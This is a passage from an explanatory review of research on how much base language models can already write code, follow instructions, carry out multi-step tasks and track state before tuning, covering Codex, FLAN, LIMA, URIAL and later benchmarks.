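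The score also depended heavily on the choice of worked examples. The best set the researchers tried produced the score of about 60 per cent, and many other sets did far worse. Failed programs often contained pieces of the examples, such as a data structure unrelated to the new problem.

The researchers also trained the models further on just 374 MBPP problems, which added about 10 percentage points at most model sizes. A model is very unlikely to learn Python from 374 short exercises, so they must mostly have helped it use what it had already picked up from the web. People could also draw out more of the ability through conversation. When a person read the model's failed program and replied with a short hint, for up to four turns, the success rate rose from 30 to 65 per cent.

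But the models generally could not predict what a program would output for a given input, even after training on that task. A human programmer who had written a short function could usually work through it by hand. Austin and colleagues concluded that what the models were doing fell far short of what we would normally call understanding.

### Why a description leads to a program

A HumanEval prompt looks like the top of a function in a Python file. A docstring in such a file is usually followed by code that does what it describes, so a model that completes the file well will write the program. Chen and colleagues say this is why Codex can turn docstrings into code. They found it harder to generate docstrings from code, which reverses the order. Question-and-answer sites have a similar order, with a programmer's problem at the top of the page and code that solves it underneath.

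Codex also behaved in ways that make sense for a program that completes documents but would be odd in an assistant. After finishing a function, it went on to write the next one, so the researchers had to cut off its output wherever a new function or class began. One of the eight attempts at the prime-number problem consists of a comment, "TODO: implement this function", and a command that does nothing. This is useless as an answer, but programmers often leave such notes in their files.

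In the clearest case, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of when the code in the prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt also told it to write correct code. The effect was stronger in larger models. In real files, mistakes near the top suggest more further down, and a better predictor is better at picking up such signs. To get the best program from a model, users therefore had to give it text that was likely to come before a good program.

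GitHub's engineers did this systematically when they built Copilot, a tool that uses Codex to suggest code as a programmer types. John Berryman, one of the researchers, describes the work as creating a "pseudo-document" whose most natural continuation is the code the user wants. Early versions sometimes suggested Python at the top of a new file in a project written in C#. Adding a line that named the language helped, but about a month later the team found that putting the file's path there instead worked much better. A file called "connectiondatabase.py" is evidently in Python and probably about databases, so its name gives the model more information than the language alone.

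### Whether this counts as untrained

OpenAI trained both GPT-3 and Codex only to predict tokens. GPT-3's training data was a general collection of text in which code was incidental, so the simple functions and web layouts it wrote are evidence of an ability it was not trained for. Codex's score of 28.8 per cent is not such evidence, because OpenAI collected its data to make the model good at programming.

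GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Google's models fall somewhere in between. The Pile's creators chose to include code from GitHub as one of many sources. Google left out source files, but Austin and colleagues mention that the training text "somewhat oversampled" web pages containing code, giving those pages more weight than their share of the web. Of these models, Google's are probably the best evidence that a small amount of code, mixed with explanations in English, can teach a large model to write short programs.

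All of the models had seen similar programs in training. Austin and colleagues admit that tasks as simple as reversing a string must appear somewhere in the training text. They looked for copied solutions by matching lines of code, and found that only 3.3 per cent of MBPP problems had more than half of their lines in any one training document. The model was therefore unlikely to be reproducing whole solutions, but such matching can miss equivalent programs, as the later search of Olmo 3's training data showed.

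By late 2026, AI agents often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But developers now train the underlying models heavily on code, so this success is poor evidence of what a model can learn from general text alone.

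## 2021–2024: How much instruction following exists before instruction tuning

Given the prompt "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", a base model may output "Give me a recipe for cake". *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives this as an example of what instruction tuning has to prevent. The output is a reasonable prediction, because a request for one recipe could easily come from a list of such requests.

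GPT-3 made the same kind of mistake. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. It wrote three more requests for stories, none of them about a frog. When they asked what a list called C was for in a short program, it wrote four multiple-choice options and didn't pick one, as if continuing an exam paper. The researchers chose prompts that would illustrate the problem, but they did not select among the replies. They report that GPT-3 answered the question about the program about half the time.

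A base model's failures therefore reveal little about how much instruction following it has learned. Researchers have looked at how much extra training or prompting it takes to fix them. If very little is enough, the base model presumably had most of the skill already.

### Tuning on some tasks and testing on others

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues asked whether tuning teaches a model to follow instructions in general or only to do the tasks in the tuning data. They started with Google's 137-billion-parameter base model, the same one that had written programs for MBPP. They rewrote 62 existing data sets as instructions, with ten different wordings for each, and sorted them into twelve groups of similar tasks. They then left out one group, tuned the model on the others, and tested it on the group they had left out. They also left out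 paraphrasing, for instance, before testing whether the model could tell if one sentence follows from another, because the two tasks are so similar.

The tuned model, called FLAN, beat GPT-3's zero-shot results on 20 of 25 data sets. The comparison slightly favors FLAN, because its results used whichever wording had worked best on practice questions. But FLAN also beat its own base model on most data sets.

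Tuning helped on only three of the seven tests that asked the model to finish a sentence or paragraph, which a base model already does. We would expect this if tuning mainly teaches a model to respond to a request rather than continue its text.

Instruction tuning helped the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but made those with 8 billion or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that the tuning tasks used up the smaller models' capacity. Later experiments successfully tuned models with 7 billion parameters, so there is no fixed size below which tuning fails.

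Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on requests like those OpenAI's customers typed. About 40 contractors wrote good replies to some 13,000 prompts and ranked the models' replies to about 33,000. OpenAI used this data for instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters.

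A good prompt narrowed this gap. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for an introductory text with examples that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. With the better text placed before every request, GPT-3 lost 71 per cent of comparisons instead of 85 per cent. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN's data, but on customers' requests this did no better than the prompt. FLAN's data is mostly tasks with short, checkable answers, while more than half of the customers' requests were for open-ended writing or ideas.

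More than 96 per cent of InstructGPT's tuning data was in English, and very little of it was about code. InstructGPT could still write a story in French about a frog and explain the purpose of a list named C in a piece of code, though the explanation was not quite correct. Nobody measured how often it succeeded at such tasks, and it often replied in English to instructions in other languages. GPT-3 could also do these tasks if the prompt was good enough. InstructGPT's knowledge of French and code must therefore have come mostly from pre-training, while tuning on English requests taught it to use that knowledge when asked.

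InstructGPT still made some mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the false premise and offered several theories. It also did worse when an instruction contained several conditions, a problem researchers later studied in work on multi-step instructions.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says that tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. It argues that tuning could teach the model only a limited amount because it used less than 2 per cent of the computation and data of pre-training. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since 2 per cent of GPT-3's pre-training is still a great deal of computation and data.

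### A thousand examples, then three

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on only 1,000 prompts with good responses, about 750,000 tokens, without reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. They were testing what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that tuning teaches it which format to use when responding to people.

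Crowdworkers compared LIMA's replies to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They preferred LIMA or had no preference in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, then the best model available, and in 65 per cent of comparisons with an OpenAI model tuned with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a version of the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples.

To test whether LIMA was only imitating its examples, Zhou and colleagues picked 20 test prompts unlike anything in the tuning data, such as a request for stand-up comedy. LIMA met the requirements of 16, compared with 44 of 50 prompts in a random sample. It could also hold a coherent conversation over several turns, although none of the 1,000 examples was a conversation. Adding 30 conversations to the tuning data made it much better at this. The samples are small. The people who wrote the training prompts had also been in contact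 with those who wrote the test prompts, so the two sets may be more alike than intended.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared tuned and base models token by token to get more direct evidence. They let a tuned model write a reply. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the reply so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model chose. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and its chat version, that token was the base model's first choice at 77.7 per cent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 per cent. The remaining tokens mostly expressed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In a reply about a dog breed, the base model's first choices included "Chihuahua" and the facts about the dog's size.

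These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are. The base model always received the tuned model's text up to that point, so after "Thank you for asking! The" it was already in the middle of a helpful answer. The models differed most in the first few tokens, where a base model on its own might have started another question. Even a few differences may also be hard to correct. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95 per cent of moves, but it could still be very difficult to work out which of its other moves to change and how.

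Lin and colleagues then tried to do without tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts a general instruction and three worked examples in front of every request. The example answers read like a polished assistant's, welcoming the question, giving a detailed list and ending with a summary that includes any safety warnings. Lin and colleagues rated responses to 1,000 instructions for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. With URIAL, the base versions of Mistral-7B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 matched or beat the versions their developers had tuned.

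### Tuning without instructions

A URIAL prompt still shows the model how to answer a request. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether models could follow instructions without being shown this. They used two base models of 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, and for comparison tuned a copy of each on LIMA's examples in the normal way. A language model then judged each model's replies against those of the normally tuned copy, with a correction for length. A score of 50 per cent means that the two were equally good.

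In their first experiment, which they call response tuning, they deleted the instructions from LIMA's examples and kept the responses. Normal instruction tuning minimises

−ln p(response | instruction)

while response tuning minimises

−ln p(response | empty text)

Response-tuned Llama-2-7B was trained on about a thousand good replies without the prompts they answered. It won 43.3 per cent of comparisons, while the base model won 2.4 per cent.

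The researchers ruled out two simple explanations. Their format labelled the two sides of the conversation "user" and "assistant", which might have cued the model to follow instructions, but with the neutral labels A and B the score was still 41.8 per cent. Some responses also began by restating the question, which would let the model learn the connection between question and response after all. When the researchers rewrote the 99 such responses among the 1,030, OLMo-7B's score hardly changed.

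FLAN had found the opposite: removing the instructions from its tuning data substantially lowered performance on unfamiliar tasks. The results probably differ because of the responses in the tuning data. Many of FLAN's were short answers such as a label or a translated sentence, which show little about how an assistant behaves, whereas LIMA's were full replies in a consistent helpful style.

### Ranking the right response

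If a base model can already connect instructions with responses, why doesn't it follow instructions? Hewitt and colleagues suspected that it gives good responses too little probability to produce them, but still ranks the right one above the wrong ones. They took pairs of instructions, each with its own response, and checked whether

p(response | instruction) > p(response′ | instruction)

where response′ is the response to the other instruction. With the instruction "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", for example, the model passes if it finds a tiramisu recipe more probable than a good answer to a question about tax. It can pass even if it thinks another recipe request is far more probable than either.

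Llama-2-7B passed the test for 80.4 per cent of pairs before instruction tuning and 77.4 per cent after. OLMo-7B passed for 74.5 per cent before and 74.3 per cent after. Guessing would give 50 per cent. By this measure, tuning did not improve either model's ability to match responses to instructions.

The test is fairly easy because a model could pass most of the time just by noticing that the response and the instruction are about the same subject. It may also be unfairly hard, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a short wrong response can easily be more probable than a long correct one. The similarity of the scores before and after tuning is therefore more informative than the scores themselves, but it doesn't show that a base model can tell a good tiramisu recipe from a bad one.

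### Poems, chess games and three rules

In the next experiment, Hewitt and colleagues tuned the models on a single narrow task, such as writing a poem with a given title, so the tuning data showed the wrong kind of response for most requests. They then gave the models the same broad range of instructions. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the narrowly tuned models won against the normally tuned copy.

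| Change to the base model | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Tuning on responses without instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Tuning on maths word problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Tuning on poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Tuning on short Python exercises (MBPP) | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Tuning on recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Tuning on chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Three hand-written rules, no tuning | 24.4 | – |

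Models tuned on one task mostly did not perform that task when given other requests. When the researchers asked the recipe-tuned model how US states got their names, it listed states and the origins of their names, and the only trace of its recipe training was the hyphen before each item. The model tuned on maths problems answered ordinary questions normally but tended to end its answers with four hash signs and a number, as its training examples did. It used the full style of those examples only for requests that resembled them.

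The chess-tuned models were the exception, answering almost every request with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues think this is partly because games nearly always start with one of a few moves, which makes the opening very easy to learn. The chess data was also the only set without ordinary language. Its prompts were two players' ratings and its responses were lists of moves, so nothing in it resembled a person's request and a reply.

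Finally, the researchers left the base model's parameters alone and adjusted its output with rules they wrote by hand. For each possible next token w, after the text x, they multiplied two probabilities:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the results add up to 1. The second probability comes from a score for each token, and adding s to a token's score multiplies its weight by eˢ. There were three rules:

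- The score for ending the reply rises by 0.06 with every token. After 100 tokens it is 6, which makes stopping about 400 times as likely relative to other tokens.
- Fifteen tokens have fixed scores. "I" gets −5, which divides its weight by about 150, because base models often used it to begin a mistaken refusal. List markers, line breaks and the exclamation mark get +1.
- Any token that the reply already contains gets −1.5, which reduces its weight to about a fifth and discourages repetition.

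With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4 per cent of comparisons. Removing the first rule reduced this to 10.4 per cent, removing the second to 16.3 and removing the third to 14.3. None of the rules depends on what the instruction asks for, so the base model must already have been able to connect a question about kickball to an explanation of kickball. This is the best evidence that pre-training alone produces some ability to follow instructions. The ability was modest, though. The researchers printed three unselected replies and considered only the one about kickball really good.

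### What the base models had read

Some of these base models may already have been trained on instruction data. Nobody outside Meta can rule this out for Llama-2. Hewitt and colleagues therefore included OLMo-7B, whose developers had not intentionally added any such data, and its results were similar.

But instruction data can also get into training text by accident. People have posted many chatbot conversations online since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and web pages collected since then may well include some. None of these studies counted such transcripts. FLAN's base model isn't a clean example of a model trained without conversations either, since Google had included dialogue in its training text.

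Chatbot transcripts can't fully explain instruction following in base models, because GPT-3 dates from 2020 and, with the researchers' prompt, still won 29 per cent of comparisons with InstructGPT. Ordinary web pages are a more likely source. Zhou and colleagues took three-quarters of LIMA's examples from public websites and edited them fairly lightly, which shows that the web already contained good pairs of requests and responses. Instruction following in these early base models is therefore probably an untrained ability. Vintage models, which are trained on text older than any chatbot, allow a stricter test.

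The problem is worse for recent base models such as those in the K2-Horizon family, whose developers deliberately added instruction data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a similar recipe of 5.9 trillion tokens of natural text followed by a 100-billion-token mix that included instruction-following data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that some models' scores improved after reinforcement learning with random rewards, a sign of contamination because such rewards should help only if the model had already trained on something very close to the test. The book names the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 base models as a major source of confusion in this kind of research. Training on the tested task also affects claims that abilities emerge suddenly.

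### Following rules that a program can check

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of this problem by using Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 checkpoints from the end of the first training stage, before the developers added the specialised mixes. The training data of both models is public.

The earlier studies relied on people or language models to choose the better reply, and such judges may reward a confident tone and a neat layout. Hewitt and colleagues' rules directly encouraged lists and exclamation marks, the latter for "positivity", according to a comment in their code. Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoided such judges by using IFEval, a test in which each request comes with conditions such as "use only lowercase" or "do not use commas", and a program checks whether the reply meets them.

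Their measure is the length of the shortest computer program that gets a model to a chosen score:

C(T_δ | θ) = the smallest length of P such that the score of P, using θ, is at least δ

Here T is the task, δ is the chosen score and θ is the model's parameters, which the program can use without adding to its length. The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of extra parameters, so URIAL's prompt and LIMA's thousand examples can both be measured in bits. Nobody can calculate the true minimum, so the researchers tried many methods and reported the shortest programs they found.

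The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reached 68.5 per cent on IFEval. The same network with random parameters scored 26.6 per cent, since even meaningless text can satisfy some instructions, such as avoiding commas. The program used to reach 68.5 per cent was about 3 megabytes, compared with nearly 24 terabytes of pre-training text. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this difference in size as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. But 3 megabytes could hold several long textbooks, so a program of that size could also teach a model something new. With programs of about 12 kilobytes, the score was still far below the maximum. Following rules precisely therefore seems to need considerably more than a URIAL-style prompt, even if a short prompt is enough to make a model sound like an assistant.

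A reply can meet every condition in IFEval and still be useless, so IFEval has the opposite weakness to the win rates. The researchers also prepared 37,000 training examples for this kind of test, so the 68.5 per cent doesn't measure what the model does by itself.

### What heavier tuning adds

LIMA suggested that more tuning data brings little benefit unless it is also more varied. But *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that on tasks with objectively correct answers, the performance of Llama and Mistral models of several sizes kept improving as a power law in the number of tuning examples. For mathematics and questions that need several steps of reasoning, a handful of examples gave the models the right style, but much of the possible improvement required more examples. The paper calls the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

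Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis should be only that a short program reaches a good score, not the highest possible one. This makes the claim easier to defend but also weaker. In their own results, full post-training (everything developers do after pre-training to produce an assistant) raised the best score they could reach. For SmolLM3, the best IFEval score rose from 49.6 to 70.5 per cent, and the best score on school mathematics problems from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent. After post-training, reaching these scores took almost no further adaptation.

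Some of this improvement came from training for the test, because SmolLM3's developers had included data based on IFEval's rules and on the mathematics problems. SmolLM3's post-training also used 37.5 billion distinct tokens, 50,000 times as many as LIMA's, and came after trillions of tokens of mid-training. LIMA's success shows that a base model needs little help to start answering requests, but it is not evidence that everything a modern assistant does was already in the base model.

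Post-training can also change what a model tends to favour. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) measured models' preference for harmless tasks over harmful ones. Base models had little or no such preference. Post-training produced it in several families of open models, more strongly in larger ones. The preference also affected what the models predicted the user would write, which we would not expect if post-training had only taught them a format for their own replies.

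## 2021–2026: Instructions with several steps

A model that can carry out each part of an instruction may still fail when the parts are combined. Chen and colleagues found this in 2021 with Codex, which OpenAI had trained on code but not tuned to follow instructions. They wrote descriptions of 13 simple string operations, such as "convert the string to lowercase" and "remove every third character from the string", then combined several in one docstring and had Codex write a function that performed them all. Each added operation cut the share of correct programs by a factor of two to three. A human programmer who can write code for two such operations can usually write it for ten, because each one needs only another line or two.

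Codex also made mistakes about which variables to change. One docstring described a function of x, y, z and w that adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of the four numbers. Codex's program added 3 to y and subtracted 4 from x, but it left w unchanged and returned only the product of z and w. If x is 5, y is 1, z is 2 and w is 6, the function should return 1 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, but the program returns 12.

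Later work studied several kinds of difficult instruction. Some instructions have a sequence of steps where each uses the result of the one before, such as "translate this letter, then shorten the translation". Others set several conditions for a single reply, such as "use fewer than 100 words and no commas". Others conflict with what the model usually does, as when a user asks for a wrong answer to a quiz question.

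### Multiplying the chances of success

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors in different steps are independent, its chance of getting all n steps right is

success = pⁿ

A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time would complete a ten-step task only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The Codex results follow roughly this pattern. With each added operation, the success rate fell to between a third and a half of its previous value.

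Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to find how many steps a model can do before its chance of success drops to 50 per cent:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

This gives about 7 steps if p is 0.9, 69 if it is 0.99 and 693 if it is 0.999. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent lets the model do tasks ten times as long, although it looks negligible on a test of single steps.

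The formula assumes that p stays the same, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues used a very easy task to test whether p stays the same. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They used tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and did not let them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, this would have taken 69 turns.

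Accuracy fell as the runs went on. Some of the decline came from the growing length of the text, since accuracy fell even when the researchers replaced all the model's earlier answers with correct ones. When they inserted wrong answers instead, accuracy fell further, and larger models were no less susceptible. Sinha and colleagues suspect that next-token training is the cause, since text that contains many mistakes is likely to continue with more. Codex had similarly written worse code after a prompt with bugs.

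Models that wrote out their reasoning first did not have this problem. They could also do many more steps in a single reply. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432.

### Steps that depend on each other

*The SIFo Benchmark* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested more ordinary sequences, using 800 prompts that each contain two to six instructions that build on one another. Some prompts ask for a series of edits to a short text. Others alternate questions about a passage with changes to it, split a school mathematics problem into steps, or give commands that the model should obey only if the user has the right password or permission. All the models were tuned. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a correct final answer.

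| Model | Editing a text | Questions and changes | School mathematics | Passwords and permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.5 | 37.5 | 91.5 | 77.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 34.0 | 43.5 | 92.5 | 82.0 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 18.0 | 39.0 | 87.0 | 72.5 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.5 | 3.0 | 64.0 | 32.0 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.5 | 1.5 | 46.0 | 26.0 |

Every model did worse on later steps. But the sequences averaged about four steps in all the tasks, so length can't explain why mathematics was so much easier than editing. Applied to GPT-4's scores, the formula gives about 98 per cent accuracy per step in mathematics and 81 per cent in editing. Many of the editing errors involved mixing up instructions. For example, Llama 3 was told to delete "the" and also deleted "film", which only the next instruction mentioned.

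The researchers counted a whole sequence as correct if the last answer was correct, which was too generous. Llama 3's final answer was right for 18 per cent of the editing prompts, all of which had at least three steps. If it had done every step correctly in those cases, it would have averaged at least 0.54 correct steps before its first error across all the prompts. The actual average was 0.40, so some final answers were right despite earlier mistakes.

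Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested a much longer sequence, in which one mistake almost certainly makes the result wrong. They had gpt-oss-120b, a tuned reasoning model from OpenAI, carry out MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code through 64 rounds of arithmetic. They gave the model small programs that did the arithmetic. It had to run them in the right order, 196 times in all, and carry four large numbers from each round to the next.

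With one hosting company, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code (62 per cent) got it exactly right, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.75 per cent per step. At 99 per cent per step, only 14 per cent would have been right. Another 71 runs never produced a code, although some of these were development runs that the researchers had stopped. Success depended on keeping the model's earlier written reasoning in its context. The most common error was putting the four numbers in the wrong order after a round.

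### Many conditions at once

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, took 216 writing tasks from IFEval, the test whose conditions a program can check, and added between one and ten compatible conditions to each. The ten models, all tuned, met most of the individual conditions, but the share of replies that met all of them fell steadily as conditions were added. GPT-4o would have been a poor judge of this, because with five conditions it passed 81.5 per cent of replies, while the checking program passed 57.4 per cent. The researchers also added up to six style rules to the Python exercises in MBPP. With more rules, the models broke more of them, but their programs still solved the exercises about as often.

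Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, tested 20 models available in mid-2025 on up to 500 instructions at once. In their test, IFScale, the model writes a business report, and each instruction names a word that the report must include. With 500 words on the list, the best model included 68 per cent of them. The two best models, which both used written reasoning, had almost perfect scores on lists of up to at least 150 words, and their scores then declined. Other models' scores declined steadily from the start, and those of the weakest dropped quickly to between 7 and 15 per cent. With lists of around 150 to 200 words, models were more likely to leave out words from the end of the list than from the beginning. With much longer lists, the omissions were spread more evenly.

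These scores went out of date within a year. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a report from a company that sells tools for monitoring AI, describes a rerun in May 2026. The newest models included all 500 words, so the company extended the list to 10,000. GPT-5.5 included about 99 per cent of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro left out nearly half at 2,000. With very long lists, GPT-5.5 sometimes replied that it couldn't fit so many words into a coherent report.

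But GPT-5.5 did far worse in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026), which tested 15 models, including Claude, Gemini and Llama assistants, with 36 kinds of condition, up to 12 at a time. In one prompt, the model must write an essay on renewable energy with exactly three paragraphs, no letter "e", no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". With seven conditions, GPT-5.5, the best of the 15, met all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the models fell below half with three conditions or fewer.

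The two tests score replies very differently. A report that includes 99 per cent of 5,000 words is still missing 50 of them, so it would fail if it had to follow every instruction. The conditions also differ, because a model can include a word once and move on, but it has to avoid a letter or keep to a word limit until the end of the reply. Vasileva found that each added condition reduced the success rate for conditions on a text's structure by about twice as much, relative to the original rate, as it did for conditions on the text's words.

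Vasileva also found only a weak correlation between failing one condition and failing another, averaging 0.067. The chance of meeting all the conditions should therefore be close to the product of the individual chances, as in the formula. However, using the overall average for every condition gives far too low a result. With eight conditions, the models met 40.7 per cent of individual conditions and all eight in 5.7 per cent of replies, but 0.407⁸ is less than 0.1 per cent. The average mixes strong models with weak ones and easy conditions with hard ones, and strong models and easy conditions account for most of the complete successes. A realistic estimate needs a separate probability for each model and condition.

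In Vasileva's test, the models did no better when they planned before writing. They handled only one or two more conditions when they could correct their replies or when the best of five attempts counted.

### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar instructions

High scores on IFEval, a well-known test of instruction following, may depend on the exact wording of its prompts. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 models on the original prompts and on close variants written by a language model. The variants reworded a prompt, added another compatible condition or changed a detail, such as "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". GPT-5 passed 95.9 per cent of the original prompts. When models had to pass all ten versions of a prompt, GPT-5's score fell by 18.3 per cent, to about 78, which was the smallest drop of any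 model. The score of the smallest Qwen3 model fell by 61.8 per cent.

If GPT-5's failures had been independent, with a 95.9 per cent chance of passing each version, it would have passed all ten only 66 per cent of the time. It passed all ten more often than that, so its failures must have been concentrated on particular prompts.

Models can fail to follow even a single easy instruction. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, gave 20 tuned models multiple-choice questions and told them to reply with only the label of the correct option. The models averaged 63.1 per cent when the labels were the numbers 1 to 4, 42.2 per cent with the letters A to D and 32.6 per cent with Roman numerals. The questions were the same, so knowledge can't explain the difference. One Phi-3 model scored 64.4 per cent with numbers and 0.03 per cent with letters. The scoring accepted only the exact label,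 so a reply that gave the letter and then repeated the answer would have failed. Lim and Lim also tested five base models and traced the preference for certain labels to pre-training.

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave tuned Qwen3.5 models instructions that conflicted with the usual task. The models had to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment or double the answer to a sum. The researchers took only the questions that a model answered correctly when asked in the normal way, and measured

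failure rate = P(normal answer despite the new instruction | correct answer to the normal question)

On a reading test for middle-school pupils, the model with 0.8 billion parameters gave the correct option 95.7 per cent of the time when told to give a wrong one. Choosing at random would have given 25 per cent, so the model was doing the usual task and ignoring the instruction. The model with 27 billion parameters failed 4.2 per cent of the time. But on one set of arithmetic problems, the largest model failed to double the answer more often than the model with 9 billion parameters.

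*Inverse IFEval* (2025) attributes such habits to tuning. Tuning data almost always has correct answers, comments in code and advice in neat lists. The test has 1,012 questions in Chinese and English, many of which ask for the opposite, such as code without comments or a deliberately wrong answer. OpenAI's o3 had the best score in English, 75.7 per cent. The largest Qwen3 model scored 54.2 per cent in the version that reasons before answering and 40.3 per cent in the version that doesn't.

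The test included no base models, so it cannot show that tuning created the habits. Some of them probably come from pre-training, as the preference for certain labels does. Web pages that answer quiz questions usually answer them correctly, so training a model to predict the next token already favours correct answers.

### Keeping track of what has changed

To follow a sequence of steps, a model has to keep track of what has changed after each one, such as the value of a variable, the words that remain or the running total. This is called state tracking, and it also helps in predicting ordinary text. If a character in a story moves a key from a drawer to a coat and later goes to fetch it, a good predictor should give "coat" a higher probability than "drawer".

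Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, tested this with short stories in which people move up to four objects between up to four places. In the explicit version, the model has to answer a question about where an object is. In the implicit version, there is no question, and the researchers check whether the model gives a higher probability to a continuation that names the correct place than to one that names a wrong place.

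On the implicit test, the accuracy of the Pythia base models rose from 53.5 per cent with 70 million parameters to 89.6 per cent with 12 billion. The 410-million-parameter model was about as accurate as the human participants, who averaged 79.3 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to the humans, who had at most 40 seconds to read each story before seeing the question, while a model can refer back to the whole text. The models also did well when the researchers replaced the objects with invented words, so they weren't just guessing from where such objects usually are.

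The researchers then compared base and tuned versions of the OLMo 2 models. Tuning raised scores on the explicit test by up to 52.4 percentage points but did not improve scores on the implicit test. For the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, the implicit score fell from 88.5 to 78.0 per cent. The base models had done no better than chance on the explicit test, although their probabilities showed that they could often track the objects. Tuning therefore mainly taught them to use this ability to answer questions, much as light tuning does with other skills.

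Next-token training can evidently teach a model to keep track of a few changes in a short text, but it is much less clear whether it can teach a model to do so reliably over a long sequence. Earlier researchers had tested models on lists of numbered boxes and their contents, and models with up to 175 billion parameters failed if their training had not concentrated on code. Codex, which had only next-token training, got much worse with every added operation. The models that completed hundreds or thousands of steps had all received extensive further training and wrote out their reasoning. None of these studies tested a base model and its tuned version on the same long sequence, so we can't tell how much of that reliability came from each stage of training.

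## 2021–2025: Step-by-step reasoning, first from prompts and then from reinforcement learning

Within weeks of GPT-3's release, some users noticed that it did better at arithmetic when they led it through a problem one step at a time. Many of them were playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which a language model continues the story from whatever the player types. Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* dates the discovery to July 2020. GPT-3 failed most multiplication problems when players asked only for the result, but it could solve them when a player wrote a scene in which a character worked through the problem in conversation.

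Records from the time support the date. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists two Twitter posts from 17 July 2020, along with screenshots from the message board 4chan. In an April 2026 article about the episode for The Atlantic, the journalist Reisner credits the 4chan gamers with inventing what AI companies now call reasoning.

Zachary Robertson described one of these early attempts in a 2020 forum post, *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*. Robertson wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by repeatedly removing the first one and adding it to a running total. GPT-3 explained the first step wrongly but recovered after a hint. The method eventually needed two separate conversations, one to return the first number and one to keep the total, and GPT-3 still got larger additions wrong. Robertson nearly gave up several times while looking for prompts that worked. One commenter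 pointed out that it is easy to overlook how much of the work the human does in such demonstrations.

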